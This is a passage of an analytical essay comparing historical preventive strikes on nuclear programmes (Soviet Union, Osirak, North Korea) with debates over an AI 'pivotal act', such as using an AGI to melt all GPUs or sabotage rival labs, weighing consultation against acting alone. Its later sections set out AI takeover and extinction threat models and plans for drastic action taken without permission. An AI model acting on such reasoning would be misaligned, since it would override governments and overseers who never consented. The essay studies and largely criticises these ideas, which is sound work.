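Von Neumann thought war was practically certain, which puts q close to 1, but the argument does not require certainty. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, later described a 1961 estimate that the American war plan would kill about 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China. Even if the early war had killed five times as many people as Harmon's committee estimated, because the Soviet army overran western Europe, the threshold E/W would have been only about 5%. Someone who thought war unlikely could therefore still have calculated that attacking would lead to fewer expected deaths.

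The weak point of this argument is r, because Harmon's committee also concluded that the attacks would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union. A surviving Soviet government would have had strong reasons to build bombs and use them. To keep r low, the United States would have had to occupy the country or go on bombing it, and then do the same to any other state that started a programme, which would have made E much larger. The inequality also treats people whom the United States would certainly have killed as equivalent to people who might die later, and many opponents of preventive war reject it because they don't accept that equivalence.

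The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed something less drastic, though scholars still argue about how much less. Between 1945 and 1948 he wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and to threaten war if it refused. Newspapers reported his November 1948 talk at Westminster School as a call for preventive war. He denied for years that he had favoured one, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had, and said that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. He had expected the Soviets to give way. His defenders stress that he wanted a conditional threat rather than a surprise attack. Whoever issues an ultimatum can learn from the other side's answer, but an ultimatum is a smaller step than an attack only if the person who issues it can still back down.

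American officials rejected preventive war several times in 1950. Truman's advisers did so in April in NSC-68, a secret review of strategy. They expected that the Kremlin would not surrender after an atomic attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and they thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war that June. In August the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country might have to start a war for the sake of peace, and the State Department disowned him. The Air Force then suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

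The idea of preventive war returned as Soviet strength grew. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. By December 1954 his official policy excluded preventive war.

The United States had less time than it realised to attack before the Soviets had a bomb. CIA analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and they repeated this in a report dated three weeks after the Soviet test in 1949. An advocate of early action could fairly say that waiting for better intelligence would have meant missing the date by four years. The next forecast was more accurate, as Truman's advisers expected the Soviets to have 200 bombs by mid-1954 and historians now put the number at about 150. But the assumption that a Soviet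 arsenal would lead to war or surrender proved wrong.

That failure does not show that waiting was safe. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, the peaceful outcome was partly luck.

The American debate over a preventive attack lasted nine years, so there was time to consult allies. When Truman hinted in November 1950 that he might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, was in Washington within days to object. Allies could point out dangers that American planners might undervalue, because Soviet troops would have reached allied cities first. The United States could also take smaller steps, such as forming NATO in 1949 and enlarging its army and bomber force. These steps were meant to make the Soviet bomb less dangerous once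 it arrived.

### Israel and the Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and that was almost ready to start. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, according to Fuhrmann. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs" and brought about another Holocaust.

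The Israeli government's deadline for the raid was the reactor's start-up, which it expected in early July or at the beginning of September. It said that bombing the reactor after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could then have ordered the raid. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, disputed the fallout claim in *Nature* in 1983. The start-up was a physical event with a date, but how firmly it ruled out a later raid depended on a calculation that outsiders could have checked.

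Begin also wanted to act before Israel's election on 30 June, because he feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would not order the attack. Peres had written to him in May to urge him not to go ahead. When someone acts early because a successor would decide differently, the successor's disagreement is some evidence against the plan, unless there is a good reason to discount the successor's judgment.

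Israel had already lobbied France and the United States, and most writers believe that its agents blew up reactor parts in a French warehouse in April 1979. Iranian jets slightly damaged the site in September 1980. These delays gave the cabinet time to debate, and it approved a raid in October 1980, more than seven months before it took place. Begin consulted over many months and went ahead despite divided advice. The heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, both had doubts.

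French engineers and international inspectors could have told Israel more about what Iraq's Osirak reactor could do, which was the main point in dispute. Israel had some reason to distrust both, since France was the seller and Iraq could expel the inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues from later evidence that Iraq did not intend Osirak to make plutonium for weapons, but wanted the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor outside inspection.

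*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid had mixed effects. It set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A few months after the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work enriching uranium. Despite great inefficiency, the programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted it ten years later. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* says that, in Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq's nuclear programme was basically drifting before the raid, with little consistent political support for a weapon.

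Dan Reiter had reached a similar view in 2005. He added that Iraq could hardly have made plutonium illegally at Osirak without losing its supply of French fuel, which would have ended the effort.

Defenders of the raid have good replies. In 2011, Hal Brands and David Palkki argued from captured Iraqi records that Saddam wanted a bomb so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of Israeli nuclear weapons. If so, Begin was right about Saddam's intentions, even if he was wrong about the reactor. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that France, a critical supplier, refused to help Iraq's programme after the attack. Without the raid, Iraq might have had a working reactor, trained staff and French support when its war with Iran ended in 1988.

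The dispute depends on what Saddam would have done if the reactor had survived. If he would have sought a bomb soon anyway, the raid delayed him by making him use a slower method. If the programme would have kept drifting, the raid created the danger it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence about the state of the programme in 1981, but archives cannot show what Saddam would have decided in 1985 or 1989. It is also misleading to judge the raid by the fact that he never got a bomb, because he invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on a war that had little to do with Osirak. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities in that war but missed others, partly because it did not know they existed.

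A mistaken raid therefore did delayed harm that the number of deaths does not measure. Braut-Hegghammer warns that an attack can drive a programme underground while giving the outside world a false sense of security. In the worked decision, L included a larger and better hidden programme, which Israel would have had to find before bombing it.

### North Korea, 1994

The North Korean crisis began when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. In May 1994 it began to remove about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. Once the rods had cooled, North Korea could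 extract the plutonium and hide it where an air strike was unlikely to hit it.

The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the North Korean site. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it", as Fuhrmann records. Perry's commanders had estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days. Even if a strike had only a one-in-three chance of starting that war, the expected toll was about 180,000 military casualties, not counting civilians in Seoul. A strike would also have missed any plutonium that North Korea had already extracted, which the CIA thought might be enough for one or two bombs.

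On 16 June 1994, while President Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending more troops, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He said that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme, then announced this on television before the White House had decided how to respond. Carter had permission to travel as a private citizen, but he went well beyond what the administration wanted. He too acted on his own judgment, although his act left everyone with more choices.

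The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. Inspectors monitored the site, and technicians sealed the 8,000 spent fuel rods in canisters. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and extracted plutonium from the same rods. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

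Waiting gave North Korea time to build a nuclear arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about fifty warheads by 2025. North Korea also helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Those who argued in 1994 that an agreement would only postpone the bomb were right about what happened.

But the agreement stopped Yongbyon from producing new plutonium for eight years. North Korea also stopped building two larger reactors, which could have supplied material for dozens of bombs a year, and never completed them. Waiting preserved the option to attack, though the option lost some value. When North Korea prepared to reopen the canisters in early 2003, President Bush had roughly the same military option as Clinton, with the same threat to Seoul, and he did not take it. North Korea may have had a few more hidden weapons by then.

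Consultation took little time considering what was at risk. Carter's visit lasted a few days and the talks about four months. The South Korean President, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton that he would not commit a single soldier to a war that began with an American strike. His government knew better than Washington what such a war would do to Seoul. South Korean officials had considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991, so the country did not always oppose the idea.

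### Physical deadlines and extrapolated ones

The evidence for a closing window differed greatly between these cases. Osirak had a start-up schedule, and the rods at Yongbyon had to cool before anyone could handle them safely. Inspectors, engineers and foreign intelligence services could check both facts. The American debate of 1945 to 1954 relied on a trend in which the Soviet Union would have more bombs each year until, at some unspecified level, the United States could no longer fight and survive.

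With a known date, a person can consult until shortly before the window closes, as the worked decision showed. Israel did roughly that. When the deadline is extrapolated, a person can't tell how long they can consult, and the deadline can move. American advocates of preventive war first wanted to act before the Soviets had a bomb, and after 1949, before they had enough bombs to destroy American cities. In March 2012 the Israeli Prime Minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said of Iran that "None of us can afford to wait much longer". Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites thirteen years later. He might answer that sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement delayed the programme, but that would mean steps short of war could keep the window open.

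Acting before a real deadline can still be a mistake. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had at most about two years' supply, so its leaders could calculate when their navy would run out of fuel. They attacked Pearl Harbor that December while they still had some, and the war ruined the country. They had correctly estimated how much time they had left but misjudged what the attack would achieve.

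Waiting for a physical deadline can make an attack less effective. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and found that those which delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent. By the time a state is close to a weapon, it usually has more sites, better hidden material and engineers who can rebuild. This is the best argument for acting on a trend. But early attacks are also the most likely to hit a programme that would have drifted or stopped anyway, because the attacker is less certain about the threat. A state considering sabotage of a rival's AI project would face the same problem, with little besides a trend to go on.

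### What the counts of cases add

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) argues that states seldom go to war to exploit a temporary military advantage. In his best-known example, Germany stayed at peace in 1905, when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled Russia, France's main ally, and German generals could expect a quick victory. It went to war in 1914, when its prospects were worse. Lebow wrote while Americans were worrying about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American missiles on the ground. His examples show that a favourable moment is not enough to cause a war, but they are weaker evidence about leaders who believe that the alternative is annihilation.

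Fuhrmann and Kreps tested that motive statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), using the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They argue that states do so when they feel highly threatened, especially by a country they have fought before. Their coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. A 2020 reproduction obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which rules out a slip in the calculation but adds no new cases.

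States have very rarely attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime. By January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps had found only two such attacks since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer counts three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure, because she adds the wartime raids on a Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany. The totals range from two to sixteen, depending on whether one includes strikes made during a wider war. Two attacks by the same country are too few for any statistical method to reveal much about the results of peacetime attacks.

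In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not seem to deter states from attacking, but individual cases suggest that it sometimes does. Fuhrmann writes that the likely military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India refrained from attacking Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. The data include so few attacks that the analysis could easily miss a real effect. It may also be that these consequences deter leaders unless they are frightened enough to accept them.

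There are more cases in which nobody carried out a plan. The table lists those in Fuhrmann's survey and adds what happened to each programme.

| Programme | Who considered attacking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Some American officials and officers, 1940s and 1950s | First test in 1949 |
| China | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Undeclared arsenal, probably since about 1967 |
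| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | Tests in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | India, 1982 to 1987 | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | United States, 1994 | First test in 2006 |

All seven countries built the bomb, and three of them already had it when some of the plans in the table were made. None has used it in war. The people who wanted to attack were usually right that their rival would become a nuclear power, but the catastrophe they expected has not followed so far. These cases support the first premise of the argument for acting now and alone, but count against the fourth. Programmes succeed less often than the list suggests, since governments rarely plan to bomb one that seems to be failing.

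The record is also too short to be very reassuring. These seven countries have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 308 years, counting roughly ten for South Africa. If each country had the same constant chance of using them every year, and the years were independent, a 1% annual chance would produce 308 years without use only about 5% of the time, which counts against a rate that high. But a 0.5% annual chance would do so about 21% of the time, and it would give a single country about a 22% chance of using a nuclear weapon within fifty years.

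The three decisions described above are even weaker evidence. Because they are well documented and ended differently, they help explain how a judgment can go wrong, but they were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often waiting works. We also cannot observe the alternative to any of them, such as a North Korea that Clinton bombed or an Iraq that Begin left alone. Gavin's *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2019) describes the tension between policymakers who want lessons from the nuclear past and good historians, who embrace uncertainty and are wary of generalising.

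The American and Soviet case is also hard to learn from because only survivors can study it. If the United States had decided to wait in a hundred worlds, and waiting had led to a war that left no historians in ninety of them, the historians in the other ten would all write that waiting had worked. Historians in the surviving worlds would write the same if the war had come in only one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it, because some think our existence is itself evidence that the risk was low.

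The effect is weaker for smaller arsenals. A war between India and Pakistan, or a North Korean attack on Seoul, would have left many historians elsewhere to record it, so the absence of such wars is better evidence. A superpower war in the 1950s would probably have left some historians too. The effect is strongest for the later Cold War, when the arsenals were largest, and people most often cite those years to show that von Neumann was wrong.

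### Imminence in the law of self-defence

Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about when a state may strike first. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into New York and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to an opinion article in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, this is still the prevailing standard for acting before an attack.

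Webster's wording covers much of the argument for acting alone. "No moment for deliberation" means that the chance to act will pass before anyone can be consulted, and "no choice of means" means that no smaller step would work. A state that has debated a raid for months will struggle to meet this test. Israel debated the Osirak raid for more than seven months before carrying it out. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it.

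Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether this leaves any room to act earlier. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* describes broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. A looser reading treats a threat as imminent if the defender has reached the "last window of opportunity", even though the attack may be some way off. Supporters of this reading consider the rival's record of hostility, its ability to attack within the foreseeable future, and whether the defender has any alternative.

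Supporters of this reading argue that waiting for an attack to begin may be suicidal when the weapon is nuclear. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* explains how the possible harm from waiting has led lawyers to consider more than when the attack is expected. Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that attacks on nuclear programmes tend to work only when the threat is still distant gives this view practical support.

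But this reading lets the attacker judge how long the window will stay open and whether anything else would work. These are the estimates that the state moving first is most likely to have skewed in favour of attacking. Almost any programme has a last moment at which a particular attack would succeed, so a test meant to limit self-defence would permit preventive war unless it also required convincing evidence that the rival will attack.

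Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, which the United States joined, divided lawyers along these lines. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) rejects the test, which Michael Schmitt and Nicholas Tsagourias had used to justify the attack. An essay on Just Security finds good reason to consider force unlawful when the threat is not imminent, even if Iran was breaking its treaty obligations. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, defends the attack, arguing that Iran was perilously close to producing several warheads.

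The United States and Israel still had the opportunity to attack Iran after June 2025. They began a second war on 28 February 2026, again with the stated aim of preventing a bomb. Most experts had said Iran was years away from one, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. By October, President Trump was repeatedly saying he might attack again after the midterm elections.

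The attacks did heavy damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the bombed facilities. But the inspectors who had visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025 have lost access to most of them. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Anyone judging how close Iran is to a bomb now has less evidence than Israel had before its first attack. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

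## Pivotal acts to stop dangerous AI

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that would stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Unlike a state's bombing of a reactor, which sets back one rival, it would stop all of them at once. The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and especially from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explained it most fully in 2021 and 2022.

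MIRI's researchers originally called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later. In November 2021 they narrowed the term to good events. Curing cancer does not qualify, because the danger from AI would remain. Preventing every hostile superintelligence would qualify, as would copying human minds into computers and running them at closer to an AI's speed. Their earlier list counted a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

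### Why the first careful group would have to act

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the idea online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in a conversation that was later published. Yudkowsky described what he considered the best case. For three months to two years, only a few developers would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability at most kinds of thinking, and they could choose not to scale it up to the point where it would destroy the world. After that, too many others would have it, so somebody would have to use that initial period to make sure that none of them could end the world.

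Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so people could not learn from the mistake and try again. It predicts that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if the strongest developers all held back, weaker ones would gain that ability later unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. It adds that a careful group could not prevent the catastrophe by building a weak, safe system, because a careless group would overtake it within months.

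The careful group would therefore have to use its AI to stop the others. It would need AI because, if people could do it unaided, they could do it today. But an AI strong enough for the job would also be strong enough to kill everyone if its makers had failed to align it, that is, to make it reliably do what they intend. *AGI Ruin* states that "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe without alignment could stop the others.

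The argument is urgent only if takeoff is fast, but a slower takeoff would not remove the problem. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that a pivotal act would be "difficult (risky or bloody)" in a slower takeoff, and that without one, AGI would spread to many actors and the first to attack would probably win. A contributor to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* expects AGI to spread this way because developers will lack the nerve or the ability to stop others from building it. A slower takeoff would give people more time to consult, but it would also give others more time to defend against the act.

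In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI with a 49% chance of killing everyone would meet that standard. That is reasonable if, as he believes, everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. But if the chance of extinction without the act is 10%, using that AI would be about five times as likely to kill everyone as doing nothing. Anyone who accepts his standard therefore has to be very sure of his forecast.

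### Melting all GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn" or "melt" all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. An AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, and find and destroy the chips.

He chose the example to show how much power a pivotal act requires, and he says he does not advocate it. The machines would have to work in an extremely complicated environment without hurting anyone, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required. The example also lets him discuss an idea no politician would accept while assuring shocked listeners that he does not plan to carry it out.

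Readers of his posts soon found practical problems with it. Ordinary processors can do some of the work of GPUs. Chip designers could learn how the machines recognise a GPU and build something the machines would miss. Governments would treat the group as an enemy and rebuild the factories, this time in a military race. One defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the chips would not be enough unless the group could also stop anyone from making new ones. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page lists an essay arguing that even shutting down every competing project might not gain much time.

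Another reader suggested destroying the world's chip factories with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's side replied that people would rebuild them within a generation and face the same danger again. The reader answered that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The arithmetic is fair, but the same reasoning can make almost any action look worthwhile if the deadline is short enough.

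The most awkward question was what a government would do to the group. If no major state backed it, the nearest authorities would presumably arrest the team and take the AI. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or be used as a threat. He is probably right, but then any group able to carry out the act could also coerce every government on earth. A mistaken decision to act would, among other harms, give that power to people nobody had chosen.

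Readers could find these problems because Yudkowsky had described the example in public. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, one easier to align but just as unacceptable politically, but did not say what it was. One reader asked him how people who ought to know about the act could find out, and whether it had the same political problems. There may be good reasons to keep such a plan secret, but outsiders found so many faults in the example that they would probably find some in the real plan too.

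### Asking for permission

Three months to two years is long enough to consult people. If the interval lasts three months on average and could end at any time, a group that spends a month consulting has a 28% risk of missing its chance to act. If the interval lasts two years on average, the risk is 4%. These are serious risks if the fate of the world is at stake, but a group could consult a few well-chosen people in much less than a month.

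A group that planned a pivotal act would have other reasons not to ask for permission. Its rivals might hear of the plan and defend themselves, or hurry to act first. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody would get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice". Governments would almost certainly refuse, since the act would destroy other people's property in every country. Yudkowsky did not expect the owners of any big AI lab, or their local governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, setting up an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

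But if the group already knows that almost everyone would refuse, that is some evidence against the plan. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that a person who cannot hold a vote should imagine one, and this group expects that it would lose. Its members could reply that the voters do not understand the danger. That is a good reason to discount objections from someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but not from people who accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

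The group also does not have to wait until it has an AGI to ask whether anyone should use one in this way. People have discussed the question for five years, so a group that built AGI tomorrow would already have had time to find out what others thought of the general idea. It would still need recent evidence to determine whether its own system was safe and how close its rivals were.

### Critch's case against the intention

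AI researcher Andrew Critch published two posts against pivotal acts in 2022. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group built a safe AGI and the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. But he did not accept that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously held that view.

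Critch's first post concentrates on the period when an organisation is still preparing for the act. Its staff would have to be willing to threaten other companies, sabotage their computers or destroy their hardware. Such people would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and as the organisation grew, they would start to distrust each other. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them. Staff who left would take news of the plan with them. Other developers would then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

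Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being first to build AGI and being able to trust it, and that a pivotal act would then raise humanity's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. On average, planning the act raises the chance of survival by two points. But if rivals learn of the plan and cut corners out of fear, and this lowers the chance of survival by three points, the plan does more harm than good. Rivals can react this way even if the company never gets to carry out the plan.

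Critch also thought the argument missed an alternative. A company close to AGI would probably develop other surprising abilities first. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and the outsiders could then help regulate everyone. He did think humanity should develop ways to disable hardware, such as electromagnetic pulse devices, in case an AI escaped or an irresponsible country was about to build one. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build and use such devices themselves.

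One critic replied that acting alone was far easier than getting the major governments to act together, and that Critch had listed the downsides of a unilateral act without comparing the two approaches. Critch answered that such an act would require preparation, and that the critic was ignoring the effects of that preparation. The critic still wanted the comparison, and claimed that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even accounting for rivals' reactions.

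The critic was right that Critch needed the comparison, but the claim about orders of magnitude is very strong. If acting alone is at least a hundred times more likely to succeed, then the chance of a successful agreement can't be higher than 1%. Someone might believe that, but few people who work on such agreements do. If an agreement has even a 10% chance, acting alone can be at most ten times more likely to succeed, and the downsides Critch describes could easily change which option is better.

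### A pivotal outcome without a single act

In his second post, Critch still thought humanity should move to a safer course, but that many institutions, rather than a single actor, could bring this about in steps. His example was an "immune system" for AI. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies could each design or install part of it. He argued that this would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would have to fear that one group was about to take over.

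Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices and monitor every computer, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused to take part. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary any adequate plan would be. He had already dismissed the idea of using AI to improve public debate as "weaksauce" in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that it might be worth doing but that Facebook's AI researchers could still destroy the world six months later.

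His questions deserve answers, because any plan to stop everyone has to deal with those who refuse. But they are even harder for a single company to answer, because everyone else would have to trust it with the devices. If several governments shared control, each could at least check what the others were doing.

A defender of pivotal acts, replying to Critch, made a better case against the slower approach. The defender distinguished actions that cause a bad outcome from actions that are merely followed by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, by blocking tests, American regulators prevented harm from faulty ones, but the virus then spread undetected. A careful AGI project that adds partners and procedures may similarly avoid causing a disaster but be too slow to stop someone else from causing one. The defender also thought it unwise to make pivotal acts taboo, because people should be able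 to discuss them openly if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one.

That last point is a good argument for consultation. Critch objected to organisations that intend to carry out a pivotal act, but people can discuss one in public without intending to carry it out. Open discussion is also much less likely to frighten rivals than a secret plan that leaks.

Other critics doubted that single acts change the world as decisively as the argument requires. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), one challenged readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years. The reply was that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future. If single decisive acts are rare in history, a person who thinks the next few months offer one should be suspicious. But past disasters left survivors, so history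 provides little evidence about a danger that would leave none.

The critics also pointed out that the term directs attention to dramatic moves. A programme that persuaded another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously might do more good than most of the acts on the list, but few people would call it pivotal. One critic estimated a chance of about 2–5% that a planned pivotal act would be the solution.

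### Whether such an act has to be unilateral

Another participant in these debates objected that there is "nothing inherently unilateral about pivotal acts". On this view, a successful international moratorium would also be a pivotal act. But states might not be able to enforce a moratorium for as long as researchers need to solve alignment. AI systems built for narrow tasks could help them enforce it for longer, for example by improving computer security and tracking the chips that developers need. Researchers could use the extra time to make more powerful systems safe.

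The other person in the exchange replied that it was hard to imagine even one American intelligence agency agreeing to use enforcement tools strong enough to matter, let alone the United States and the European Union. Almost everyone else with influence over the future would still learn of the act only afterwards, and the loss of trust could make a catastrophe more likely.

The two people disagreed partly about what "pivotal act" means. For the first, a pivotal act can take years of negotiation and include everyone who might object, while for the second it has to come as a surprise. The first meaning fits the original goal of stopping anyone from building dangerous AI. Under that meaning, "somebody must do something very large" does not imply "we must do it now, alone". Anyone who draws that conclusion has to show that a collective act would come too late or be too weak.

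A government's support would not by itself solve the problem. If one state melted everyone else's chips, other states would still see it as acting alone. The same would have been true if the United States had launched the preventive war on the Soviet Union that American officials debated.

### Kosoy's question

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thought that Critch and Christiano were right to call the pivotal-act strategy hostile, but she noticed that they tended to assume a slow takeoff with many competing developers. She asked what a group should do if takeoff was fast and the first developer to succeed would dominate. Her first choice was a trustworthy multinational project, but she also considered the case where nobody could create one and a single group could build an aligned AI by itself.

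She proposed that the group should bind itself with public promises. The most important was that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. The group would obey international law and any local law consistent with it. It would share cures and other useful technology, and set up space colonies that most people could choose to join. It would not give weapons to one side in a war, except to prevent massive violations of human rights. It would use superhuman powers of persuasion only to make valid arguments for true conclusions.

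Kosoy allowed the group to break the law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. Suppose another lab was about to build an AI that would kill millions of people. The group could sabotage the lab, but the rule requires consultation first: the group has to try persuading the lab to stop and getting the authorities to act, unless it has good reason to think neither would work in time. The plan also needs a better AI than Yudkowsky's does, because the AI has to find good plans that respect a long list of promises instead of doing the single task of melting GPUs.

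A commenter asked what evidence could show in advance that takeoff would be fast, that one actor would dominate, and that the act would work. The commenter could think of two possibilities. The group might rely on clever game theory, as von Neumann did when he argued for attacking the Soviet Union. Or it might lack such evidence but choose an act that would be pivotal if its picture of the world was right and would fail harmlessly if it was wrong.

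Kosoy answered that she needed to know in advance only that her AI was aligned, not whether takeoff would be fast. Before she believed it was aligned, she would want a detailed mathematical theory tested by experiments. She thought the evidence about whether takeoff would be fast was far from conclusive. The commenter thought her rules were mostly good, but worried more about other people, who might do something that would slightly improve humanity's chances if takeoff was fast and be terrible otherwise.

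The commenter's example was a nuclear war. It would probably kill fewer than a billion people, so someone might decide that starting one was justified to prevent superhuman AI. The commenter would still want that person not to do it. It would be a terrible general policy to let anyone who foresees the end of the world do whatever they think will prevent it, as long as fewer than a billion people die. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because many people have sincerely predicted the end of the world, and the policy would allow each of them to act.

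### Acts that fail harmlessly

The commenter's suggestion makes a useful test. Someone considering a drastic act should list the beliefs that justify it, then ask what the act would do if each were false.

Let f be the probability that takeoff will be fast and that one actor will dominate. Let G be the gain from acting if both happen, and H the harm from acting if they don't. As in the worked decision, the act is worth doing if f × G is greater than (1 − f) × H.

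Let f be the probability that the belief behind a pivotal act is true, G the good the act does if the belief is true, and H the harm it does if the belief is false. If H is zero, the act is worth doing however small f is, as long as G is positive. If H is large, the decision depends heavily on f, which the person most eager to act has probably overestimated. Suppose G is three times H. Someone who puts f at 50% will expect three times as much gain as harm, so the act will look excellent. If f is really 10%, the expected harm is three times the expected gain. When H is zero, people do no harm by acting on an overestimate of f, so they have less need for someone else to correct their forecasts.

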